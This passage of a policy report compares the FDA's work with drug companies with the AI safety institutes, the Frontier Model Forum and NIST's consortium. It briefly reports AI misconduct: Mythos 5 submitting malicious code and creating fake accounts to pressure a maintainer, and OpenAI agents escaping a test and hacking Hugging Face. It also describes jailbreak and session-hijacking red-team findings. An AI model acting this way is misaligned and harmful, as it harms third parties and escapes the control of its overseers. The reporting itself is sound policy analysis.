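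Capture is harder to identify because patients press for the same approvals as companies. An official who gives in to dying patients may reach the same decision as one who wants to please a drug company. Three of the six committee members who voted for eteplirsen represented patients or consumers, and when FDA leaders approved aducanumab, they cited the needs that patients had described.

The argument for contact is that regulators who keep their distance set worse standards. The kidney markers support this, since the reviewers' main objections were to study designs that earlier advice could have changed. So does HIV, where the FDA would have struggled to validate surrogate endpoints without data from several companies. The House investigators recommended that the FDA record its meetings, set rules for joint documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, but even they did not ask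 it to stop working with companies. Updating the guidance may matter most. If the FDA had worked out its position on amyloid with many companies before Biogen's trials failed, Dunn's office would have had less to improvise, and the statisticians' doubts would probably have surfaced earlier.

### Disputes over officials in 2025 and 2026

The rules on consortia do little about an official's private dealings. George Tidmarsh had led the drug centre for three months when the health department placed him on leave in the autumn of 2025. The FDA was investigating a complaint from Kevin Tang, an investor and former colleague, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDER chief George Tidmarsh resigns as deleted LinkedIn post prompts Aurinia lawsuit*. Tidmarsh resigned that weekend. Aurinia, a drug company that Tang chairs, sued him, alleging a vendetta and extortion against Tang. Tidmarsh said he was removed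 because he had questioned whether Commissioner Marty Makary was lawfully approving drugs under a new priority voucher scheme, according to BioCentury's *Tidmarsh ousted as CDER head amid lawsuit alleging abuses* (2025).

In October 2026 Tidmarsh filed his own suit, accusing Tang and Aurinia of defamation. He alleged that Vinay Prasad, the former head of the FDA's biologics centre, had solicited the accusations, according to BioCentury's *Former CDER Director Tidmarsh says Prasad orchestrated ouster*. These are claims in litigation. If Aurinia's version is right, an official used the agency's power against a company, which is the opposite of capture. A company deciding whether to show its failed compounds to FDA scientists would worry at least as much about that as about favours to its rivals.

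In another case, Alicia Jackson, who directs a separate federal agency that invests in medical research, publicly endorsed the FDA's removal of prominent warnings from hormone replacement therapies. At the time she owned at least $115,000 in shares of a business that helps patients get menopause treatments, according to Johnson and Roberts (2026), in *Top U.S. Health Official Backed a Medication Policy Shift*. Ethics experts told Johnson and Roberts that this was an "obvious conflict of interest". It may not have broken section 208, though, because the section covers taking part in a decision, and endorsing another agency's decision may not qualify. FDA staff also raised concerns about conflicts in 2026, before a panel met to discuss peptides, according to RAPS's regulatory affairs newsletter, *This Week at FDA*.

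The drug centre's safeguards depend heavily on its leaders, who approve each partnership and decide when an adviser must step aside. Those leaders have changed often. After Tidmarsh left, the FDA chose Richard Pazdur, who had worked there for 26 years, to run the centre (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Names Pazdur Top Drug Regulator After Tidmarsh Resigns*, 2025). Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, and the department named Sara Brenner to follow him (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The kidney consortium took 12 years from its launch to reach a marker panel for people, so companies that join a similar project now cannot know who will apply the rules when it ends.

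## What power do government AI safety institutes have over AI companies?

The FDA has to limit how closely it works with drug companies because it later decides whether they may sell their products. The British and American AI safety institutes make no such decision, so they can't be pressed into approving a dangerous model. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mainly because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let them, and those companies can stop giving the institutes access.

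### Two institutes with new names

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, took over a task force that had £100 million in initial funding. According to its website, it is a directorate of a government department, not a separate agency like the FDA.

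Researchers at the UK's institute check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias and free speech.

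AISI has grown since then. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for its testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has recruited top technical staff even though it pays less than the companies. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect.

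The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the Commerce Department that has little experience regulating companies. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also convened a large consortium of companies and universities, but its access to unreleased models came from the separate agreements with the two companies.

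In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. The British and American governments had now dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, but they kept testing whether models could help people with weapons and hacking.

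### What the law lets them demand

AISI cannot compel a company to do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI "is not a regulator". According to the report, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about a risk. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to require access and to stop a model's release.

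The government had promised to fill some of these gaps. Responding to an earlier committee's report, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even that plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary role. By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating this, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law does not forbid training as such. Even a ban on training in Britain would not cover a model that a company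 trains in California and offers to British customers.

American law gives CAISI no further power over AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump issued an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government early access. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but state laws cannot give powers to a federal institute.

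The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much more authority. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

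The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but not its rules on general-purpose models.

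| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it test a model before release? | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Mainly through the company's duties; its own power to test is chiefly for checking compliance |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it get a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can it punish a company? | No | No | Yes, through fines that the Commission imposes |

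None of the three has the FDA's gatekeeping power, since developers can release models without their permission. Even in Europe, the burden is on the Commission to find fault with a model.

### Forty days without Mythos 5.1

AISI's access to AI models proved fragile in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved organisations only, without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and it had let similar American organisations take part (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

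The explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems first, reasoning that "they're American companies". Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision.

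Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after its launch. The administration described the restriction as its policy for every new frontier model, so the interruption may have been longer.

AISI had done nothing to provoke this, and the companies had not complained about its tests. It lost access because the British government had no law to counter a request from Washington. Such a law might have had limited effect, because, as the House of Commons committee pointed out, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could still make access to its customers depend on testing, just as the Swiss companies Roche and Novartis must obey the FDA to sell drugs to Americans. But Britain's market is much smaller than America's,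 and in September Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking a British law and defying the White House.

### Requests from the White House

The White House has had far more effect on releases than either institute. In June 2026 it blocked two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over "national security concerns", and lifted the block after weeks of negotiation. Kelly describes the measure as temporary export restrictions that in effect banned foreign users. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. One person familiar with the clearinghouse told CNBC that it would also decide which companies could use new models. These details come from CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, a White House official insisted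 that testing is voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

Both accounts are partly right. As the official said, no statute requires AI companies to get approval, but the government can still influence a company because it can block its sales abroad. The report doesn't mention CAISI, so it doesn't show whether the institute's tests played any part. A company that wants to avoid a repeat of June has a reason to satisfy the White House, but it has a reason to satisfy CAISI only if the White House listens to the institute.

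Some of these informal requests have since become signed promises. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Ten days later Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

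The companies have to hire auditors a month before they know the standards. They also choose and presumably pay the auditors, who may hesitate to displease a client. The FDA accepts tests that a company has paid for, but its own reviewers check the data and can refuse the application. The accord is voluntary, and a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps an unfriendly White House.

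### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

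Parts of the proposal resemble the FDA's rules for new drugs. The waiting period is like the 30 days a company must allow before its first trial in people, and the power to block training is like a clinical hold. The proposal would apply earlier than most of the EU's enforcement powers because it covers models that nobody outside the company has used.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This is the familiar charge that established companies ask for rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic could indeed pay for outside testers and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. But the waiting period and the power to block training would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Just as no drug company wanted to pay for a kidney test alone, Amodei may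 also want a law because a developer loses ground if it slows down alone but not if everybody does.

Foreign competition is a better objection. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close in ability to the American ones, Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between two-sevenths and three-quarters of that lead. This estimate is crude, because it covers only one ability and the American companies could keep selling their existing models during the wait. Still, a law that left Chinese developers alone would have a real downside, and Amodei's supporters need to show that the extra time would improve safety enough to justify it.

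In July a bipartisan House bill proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored it after an OpenAI model hacked another organisation's systems. Neither his bill nor Amodei's plan was law in early December 2026, so CAISI could still only ask companies to cooperate.

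### Has an institute anything to offer?

People who doubt that AI institutes could copy the FDA argue that an institute that doesn't approve products can't offer companies the same incentive to cooperate. Merck and Novartis shared their kidney data because a marker that the FDA accepted would be useful in every later drug application.

Suppose a new AI model will earn its developer $20 million a day, and waiting for an institute's tests would delay the launch by ten days, at a cost of $200 million. A drug company would accept such a delay because it can't sell a drug without approval. The AI company can launch without waiting, so it will wait only if it thinks the tests are worth at least $200 million. They would be worth that much if the company believed they would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by two percentage points, but nothing if it thought its own staff would find the same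 problems.

In practice, institutes can test a model while the company finishes its own checks. This makes cooperation much less burdensome and probably explains much of it. It also means the institute's work has to fit the company's launch date.

The sceptics' second point is about standards. When the FDA accepts a test, people know roughly what the acceptance is for, because the law requires drugs to be safe and effective. For AI, the first gap on the House of Commons committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. AISI could report, for example, that it broke a model's safeguards in six hours, but no law or agreed standard determines whether that is a pass or a fail.

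On the other side, people point to several things that governments have and companies want.

A government knows things about weapons and hostile states that a company cannot lawfully find out. In August 2025, Anthropic described a filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. The filter separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones, and in preliminary tests it sorted about 96% of them correctly. The government's secret knowledge is the best parallel to what the FDA knew about other companies' failures, and the government could share it without approving anything. But the agency that helped was not an AI institute, and secret files are of little use for predicting whether a model will ignore its instructions, which developers know more about than the government does.

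**Purchasing.** Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help write the testing requirements for AI that runs critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service then certify firms to do the testing. A company selling to hospitals or power stations would have to meet the requirements, which would give AISI's methods some of the value of an FDA decision. This is still a proposal. It would need ministers to widen AISI's remit, and it would affect only companies that wanted those customers.

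An AI safety institute's credibility may give it some power, because a developer may want to tell the public that a government has tested its model. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 suggests that the company can manage without this, but the evidence is weak because the model went only to selected organisations that already trusted Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) reputation has also become harder to protect since July 2026, when models took unauthorised actions against real people during its hacking tests. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm, published a report and tightened its security. The FDA seldom runs this kind of risk, because drug companies do most of the testing and the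 agency reviews the results.

Companies may cooperate now so that legislators see no need to compel them by law. But the threat of a law works only if companies believe it, and in Britain the government promised one and then lost interest. By autumn the pressure was rising again. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In the United States, the June restrictions showed companies that the government would act even without a new law. Amodei's proposal complicates the argument because he seems to want a law more than he fears one.

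Of these four, secret knowledge has the strongest evidence behind it, and the prospect of law probably matters most to the companies. An institute depends on intelligence agencies for secret knowledge and on politicians for law. AISI does have a route to politicians through its vice-chair, Jade Leung, who also advises the British government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

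### What companies did with the findings

The supporters' strongest argument is that companies have let both institutes test unreleased models since 2024, although some were slow to start. That year, according to Computer Weekly, a British parliamentary committee was concerned by reports that AISI could not access some developers' models despite the Bletchley promise. Sceptics reply that access is only useful if a company changes something when an institute finds a problem.

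AI companies have acted on the institutes' findings in several cases. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, which OpenAI published in September 2025, describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that, combined with a trick that hijacks the AI, let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the customer on other websites about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of a jailbreak the government testers found.

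Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's department, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. The number is useful, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws companies fixed or how many they would have found on their own.

An earlier case went differently. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, and most of the time got answers that the model's safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November. Anthropic could have taken the findings seriously and still released the model. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and Anthropic could reasonably have judged that this model knew too little for a jailbreak to be very dangerous.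 But if the FDA had found a comparable failure in a drug's main protection against harm, the company would have had to address it before selling the drug, whereas Anthropic could decide for itself whether to address the weakness before release.

There seems to be no public case of a company cancelling a release, or delaying it for long, because an institute objected. This may be because institutes usually object in private, or because no model they tested was bad enough. The public cases suggest that companies act quickly on findings when the flaw is easy to fix and would embarrass them anyway. This is useful, and roughly what the kidney companies got from the FDA's criticism of their study designs. It is much less reassuring about a flaw that would take months to fix when a rival is about to launch.

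The European AI Office is a partial test of the sceptics' argument, because it can give companies something like the FDA's acceptance. The AI Act lets a developer use an approved code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

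Sceptics can take this as support, since most of the leading American developers signed up to a shared method once a regulator's acceptance of it had value. They signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so the prospect of enforcement was enough. But Meta decided it could meet the same duties in its own way, as the act allows, much as a drug company can argue for an unqualified biomarker in its own application. Drafting the code also took a year of meetings but no shared data. Companies had to describe how they would test their models, but did not have to show rivals any that had failed.

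## How do the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Frontier Model Forum compare with the Critical Path Institute?

Two American bodies have tried to get AI companies to cooperate more closely than Europe's code of practice requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the US AI Safety Institute, convened a large consortium around the institute. The leading developers set up a smaller organisation of their own, the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike C-Path, neither body acts as an intermediary between a regulator and rival companies.

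### NIST's consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and published its first list of members the following February. The list (NIST, 2024) includes Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, as well as Bank of America, a university business school and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. The consortium started with about 200 members and had more than 290 by the end of 2024. By contrast, C-Path's kidney consortium had 16 drug companies, all with their own laboratories and safety tests. A group as broad as NIST's is useful for finding out whether a bank can follow a guideline, but it is a poor place for a developer to describe a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model.

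Each consortium member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory, in this case NIST, and an outside organisation. The law on these agreements lets the laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not money. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and the agreement must name every person who takes part, even informally. The FDA's cooperative agreement with C-Path has a similar name, but its main purpose is to fund C-Path.

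In 2024 the consortium's members worked on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, model security, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They met in person for the first time that December. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented a template that organisations could use to report how they manage risk, early conclusions on how to test models for chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse.

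Little is public about what happened next. In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement that removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. The government renamed the institute that June. When NIST announced news of the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described it as the first in some time and said the agency had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That criticism is slightly unfair, since NIST had published a summary of the December meeting. But the consortium has produced nothing comparable to the FDA team's long report on the kidney markers, which let outsiders see both the evidence and its faults.

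By May, NIST had renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, widened its aims to include innovation and the adoption of American AI, and invited new members. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, two and a half years after it published the first list of members. The FDA made its decision on the kidney markers 25 months after C-Path's consortium launched. This comparison overstates C-Path's advantage, because Merck and Novartis brought tests they had already developed and no change of government interrupted the work. Still, a company would hesitate to share its secrets with a group whose purpose can change after an election.

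The consortium now has six task groups. Five will draft standards for testing AI systems, build tools for assessing risk, look for gaps in the science of evaluation, study the weaknesses of generative models for intelligence analysts, and write templates for documenting models and data. The sixth, on chemical and biological security, is restarting. Its subject is the closest to that of a C-Path project, but its task is to "share insights" about evaluation methods, which falls well short of validating one.

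Members may publicly describe the consortium only in wording that NIST supplies, which includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". In the kidney project, the FDA did not evaluate any company's drug either, but it did evaluate the test. NIST plans to pass its draft standards to private standards organisations, which will decide what to do with them.

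### The companies' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each company has one seat on the board, and four of the six directors run policy or public affairs for their employers.

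The Forum sells nothing, but the companies that govern it sell competing products. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the Forum's executive director, states its tax status, which is the one American law gives to trade associations. C-Path is a charity, and the FDA can fund it under section 566, which covers only charities and universities. If Congress copied that section for AI, the Forum could not be the partner. Meserole told the House Homeland Security subcommittee that the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he declined to argue for particular measures.

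The Forum had revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, roughly a sixteenth of C-Path's. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside research funded by the four founding companies and by philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025.

One of the projects is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the research group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original micrographs, cover problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses. A model that answers them well could help someone whose experiment has failed, whether that person is making a vaccine or a weapon. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but is waiting for a review of whether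 publishing them would be dangerous. C-Path has not had this difficulty because publishing a better kidney marker poses little danger.

The Forum's own publications mostly explain how companies can manage severe risks. Its four technical reports cover assessing dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, designing safeguards and using outside assessors. A shorter May 2025 brief describes an "emerging industry consensus" on the biological ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. This is useful to know, though the threshold would restrain the same companies that make up the consensus. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale the Forum proposed in November 2026, which grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to use. The Forum modelled the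 scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum's most distinctive achievement is a contract that all its members signed in March 2025. They agreed to share information about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Defining what the companies could share took a year of work with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not report how much members shared or how many flaws they fixed as a result.

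The six companies managed this without a regulator because a trick that works on one company's model often works on the others, so a lab that hears of one can use the information the same day. For much the same reason, the drug companies that mapped genetic variations in 1999 did not need the FDA. A company's early findings about what its next model can do are harder to share, since a rival could learn from them where the company is ahead.

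No government is a party to the agreement. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes sharing with government as voluntary and possibly informal, depending on what both sides find useful. Meserole noted that many developers have their own channels to CAISI, as the institute is now called. So companies talk to the government individually and to each other without it. In C-Path's consortia, FDA scientists advise all the companies together.

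### The three side by side

| | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum | C-Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | A government research agency | A nonprofit that the member companies govern | An independent nonprofit |
| Who pays | NIST pays its own staff; members contribute expertise, products, data or models | Mainly the member companies, with philanthropists adding to the safety fund | The FDA (43%), companies, foundations and others |
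| Who holds shared data | No pooled collection is public | The Forum runs a confidential channel between members | C-Path |
| Government's role | Convener and party to every contract | None in the sharing agreement | The FDA funds and advises |
| Legal agreement | A research agreement between NIST and each member | One information-sharing agreement among the companies | One agreement per consortium, covering data and patents |
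| Product | Draft standards, templates, shared findings | Reports, research grants, shared jailbreaks | Databases and tools for qualification |
| Who decides it is good enough | Private standards organisations, for the draft standards | The companies | The FDA |

The last row matters most. C-Path can take money from drug companies and still produce evidence that people trust, because the FDA checks it afterwards. If nobody outside the Forum has to accept its work, its members have little reason to pay for evidence that would convince a sceptic.

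### A hypothetical shared test

In a hypothetical case, six rival AI labs each have their own test of whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. They want one test that they and governments can rely on, and they follow the same process as C-Path's kidney consortium.

1. The labs sign a contract on who sees the data and who may use the finished test. This step has an owner, because the Forum could extend its 2025 agreement.
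2. They state the test's purpose, as the FDA requires in a context of use. Suppose it is that a model scoring below a certain mark may go on sale without extra safeguards against biological misuse. The Forum partly owns this step, since it has already published on thresholds.
3. Each lab repeats another lab's test. Drug companies could do this by sharing a method, but here the second lab would also need its rival's models, with the safeguards switched off. No lab is likely to hand these over. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have had access to several companies' models, but under separate arrangements and not to compare the companies' tests. This step has no owner.
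4. Someone checks the scores against reality. For the kidney markers this meant looking at slices of rat kidney. Here it means a trial in which untrained volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with the model's help, to see whether the model makes a difference. This step has no owner.
5. Someone who works for none of the labs pools the results and analyses them. C-Path does this for drug companies, and nobody does it for AI companies.
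6. The labs submit the evidence. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency took the kidney package, but no American body accepts submissions of this kind for AI tests.
7. Someone decides whether the test is good enough for its stated purpose. In the United States, nobody has this job. In Europe the AI Office can judge whether a company has met its duties, which is not the same as ruling on a test for everyone.

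The fourth step is the reason the labs would need each other. Suppose each contributes four models, and the trials find that 8 of the 24 help volunteers. The shared test flags 7 of those 8, and also 3 of the 16 harmless models. It catches 88% of the dangerous models, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to nearly 100%. That is imprecise, but far better than one lab could do alone. If a lab had a single dangerous model and the test caught it, the interval would run from 2.5% to 100%.

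If each trial cost $500,000, all 24 would cost $12 million. That equals the entire AI Safety Fund, most of which has already gone to other projects, and is four times the Forum's 2025 revenue. The six companies could afford $2 million each, but no one has asked them to contribute it, and a lab that refused to pay could still use the finished test.

A test that misses one dangerous model in eight would, if used for the labs' stated purpose, let that model go on sale without extra safeguards. A regulator might find that unacceptable and narrow the claim, as the FDA did with the kidney markers, by ruling that a high score triggers safeguards but a low score does not show that a model is safe. The companies have less reason to narrow the claim themselves, because a test that can clear a model for release is worth more to them than one that can only delay it.

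A fixed set of questions for testing AI models can become useless as the models improve, whereas a marker that detects kidney damage in rats today will still do so in ten years. Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability. An AI test that took six years to qualify, as some of the FDA's questionnaires did, would probably no longer distinguish between models by the time of the decision. The labs would do better to validate a procedure for writing and checking new questions than to validate any particular list of them.

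### What the labs say about antitrust law

AI companies have suggested for years that antitrust law is a barrier to working together on security. The online law and policy journal Just Security reported that employees of some leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason there is not more cooperation. The article quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour (a rule protecting anyone who stays within its limits), these lawyers were unlikely to allow any significant contact between the labs' ordinary staff. This was too pessimistic, because the Forum's members signed their agreement a year later. But the agreement took a year to draft, and C-Path's consortium also needed extensive legal work. A company that would rather not share can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

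How serious the antitrust concern is depends on what the companies want to do together. Joint research on a test for dangerous capabilities is the sort of work that the National Cooperative Research Act protects, for AI companies as much as for drug companies. Miller, a lawyer, argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because it restricts what the companies offer their customers. The drug consortia are no precedent for such an agreement, because C-Path's members never agreed on when to launch their drugs.

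By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry were discussing a slowdown. After OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that no lab wants to slow down alone, which is also the problem behind Amodei's proposed law.

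A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government alongside other labs, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories' request resembles the FDA's 2004 report in that people inside the field said that tools were missing and that the government should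 help build them.

Lawfare described a leading company's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article called a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the antitrust problem. In September Amodei wrote that coordinating on the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported the claim that this could harm paying subscribers.

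The plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements, and they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders called for the same thing. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a new reason to keep its scientists away from meetings with rivals, including meetings about virus tests.

The AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push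 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, though, since a company that feared a race could reasonably accept either a law or a private agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure the safety talks. The critics' concern about breadth is reasonable, because a general exemption would let the largest companies limit what they sell without anyone having to check that safety was the reason.

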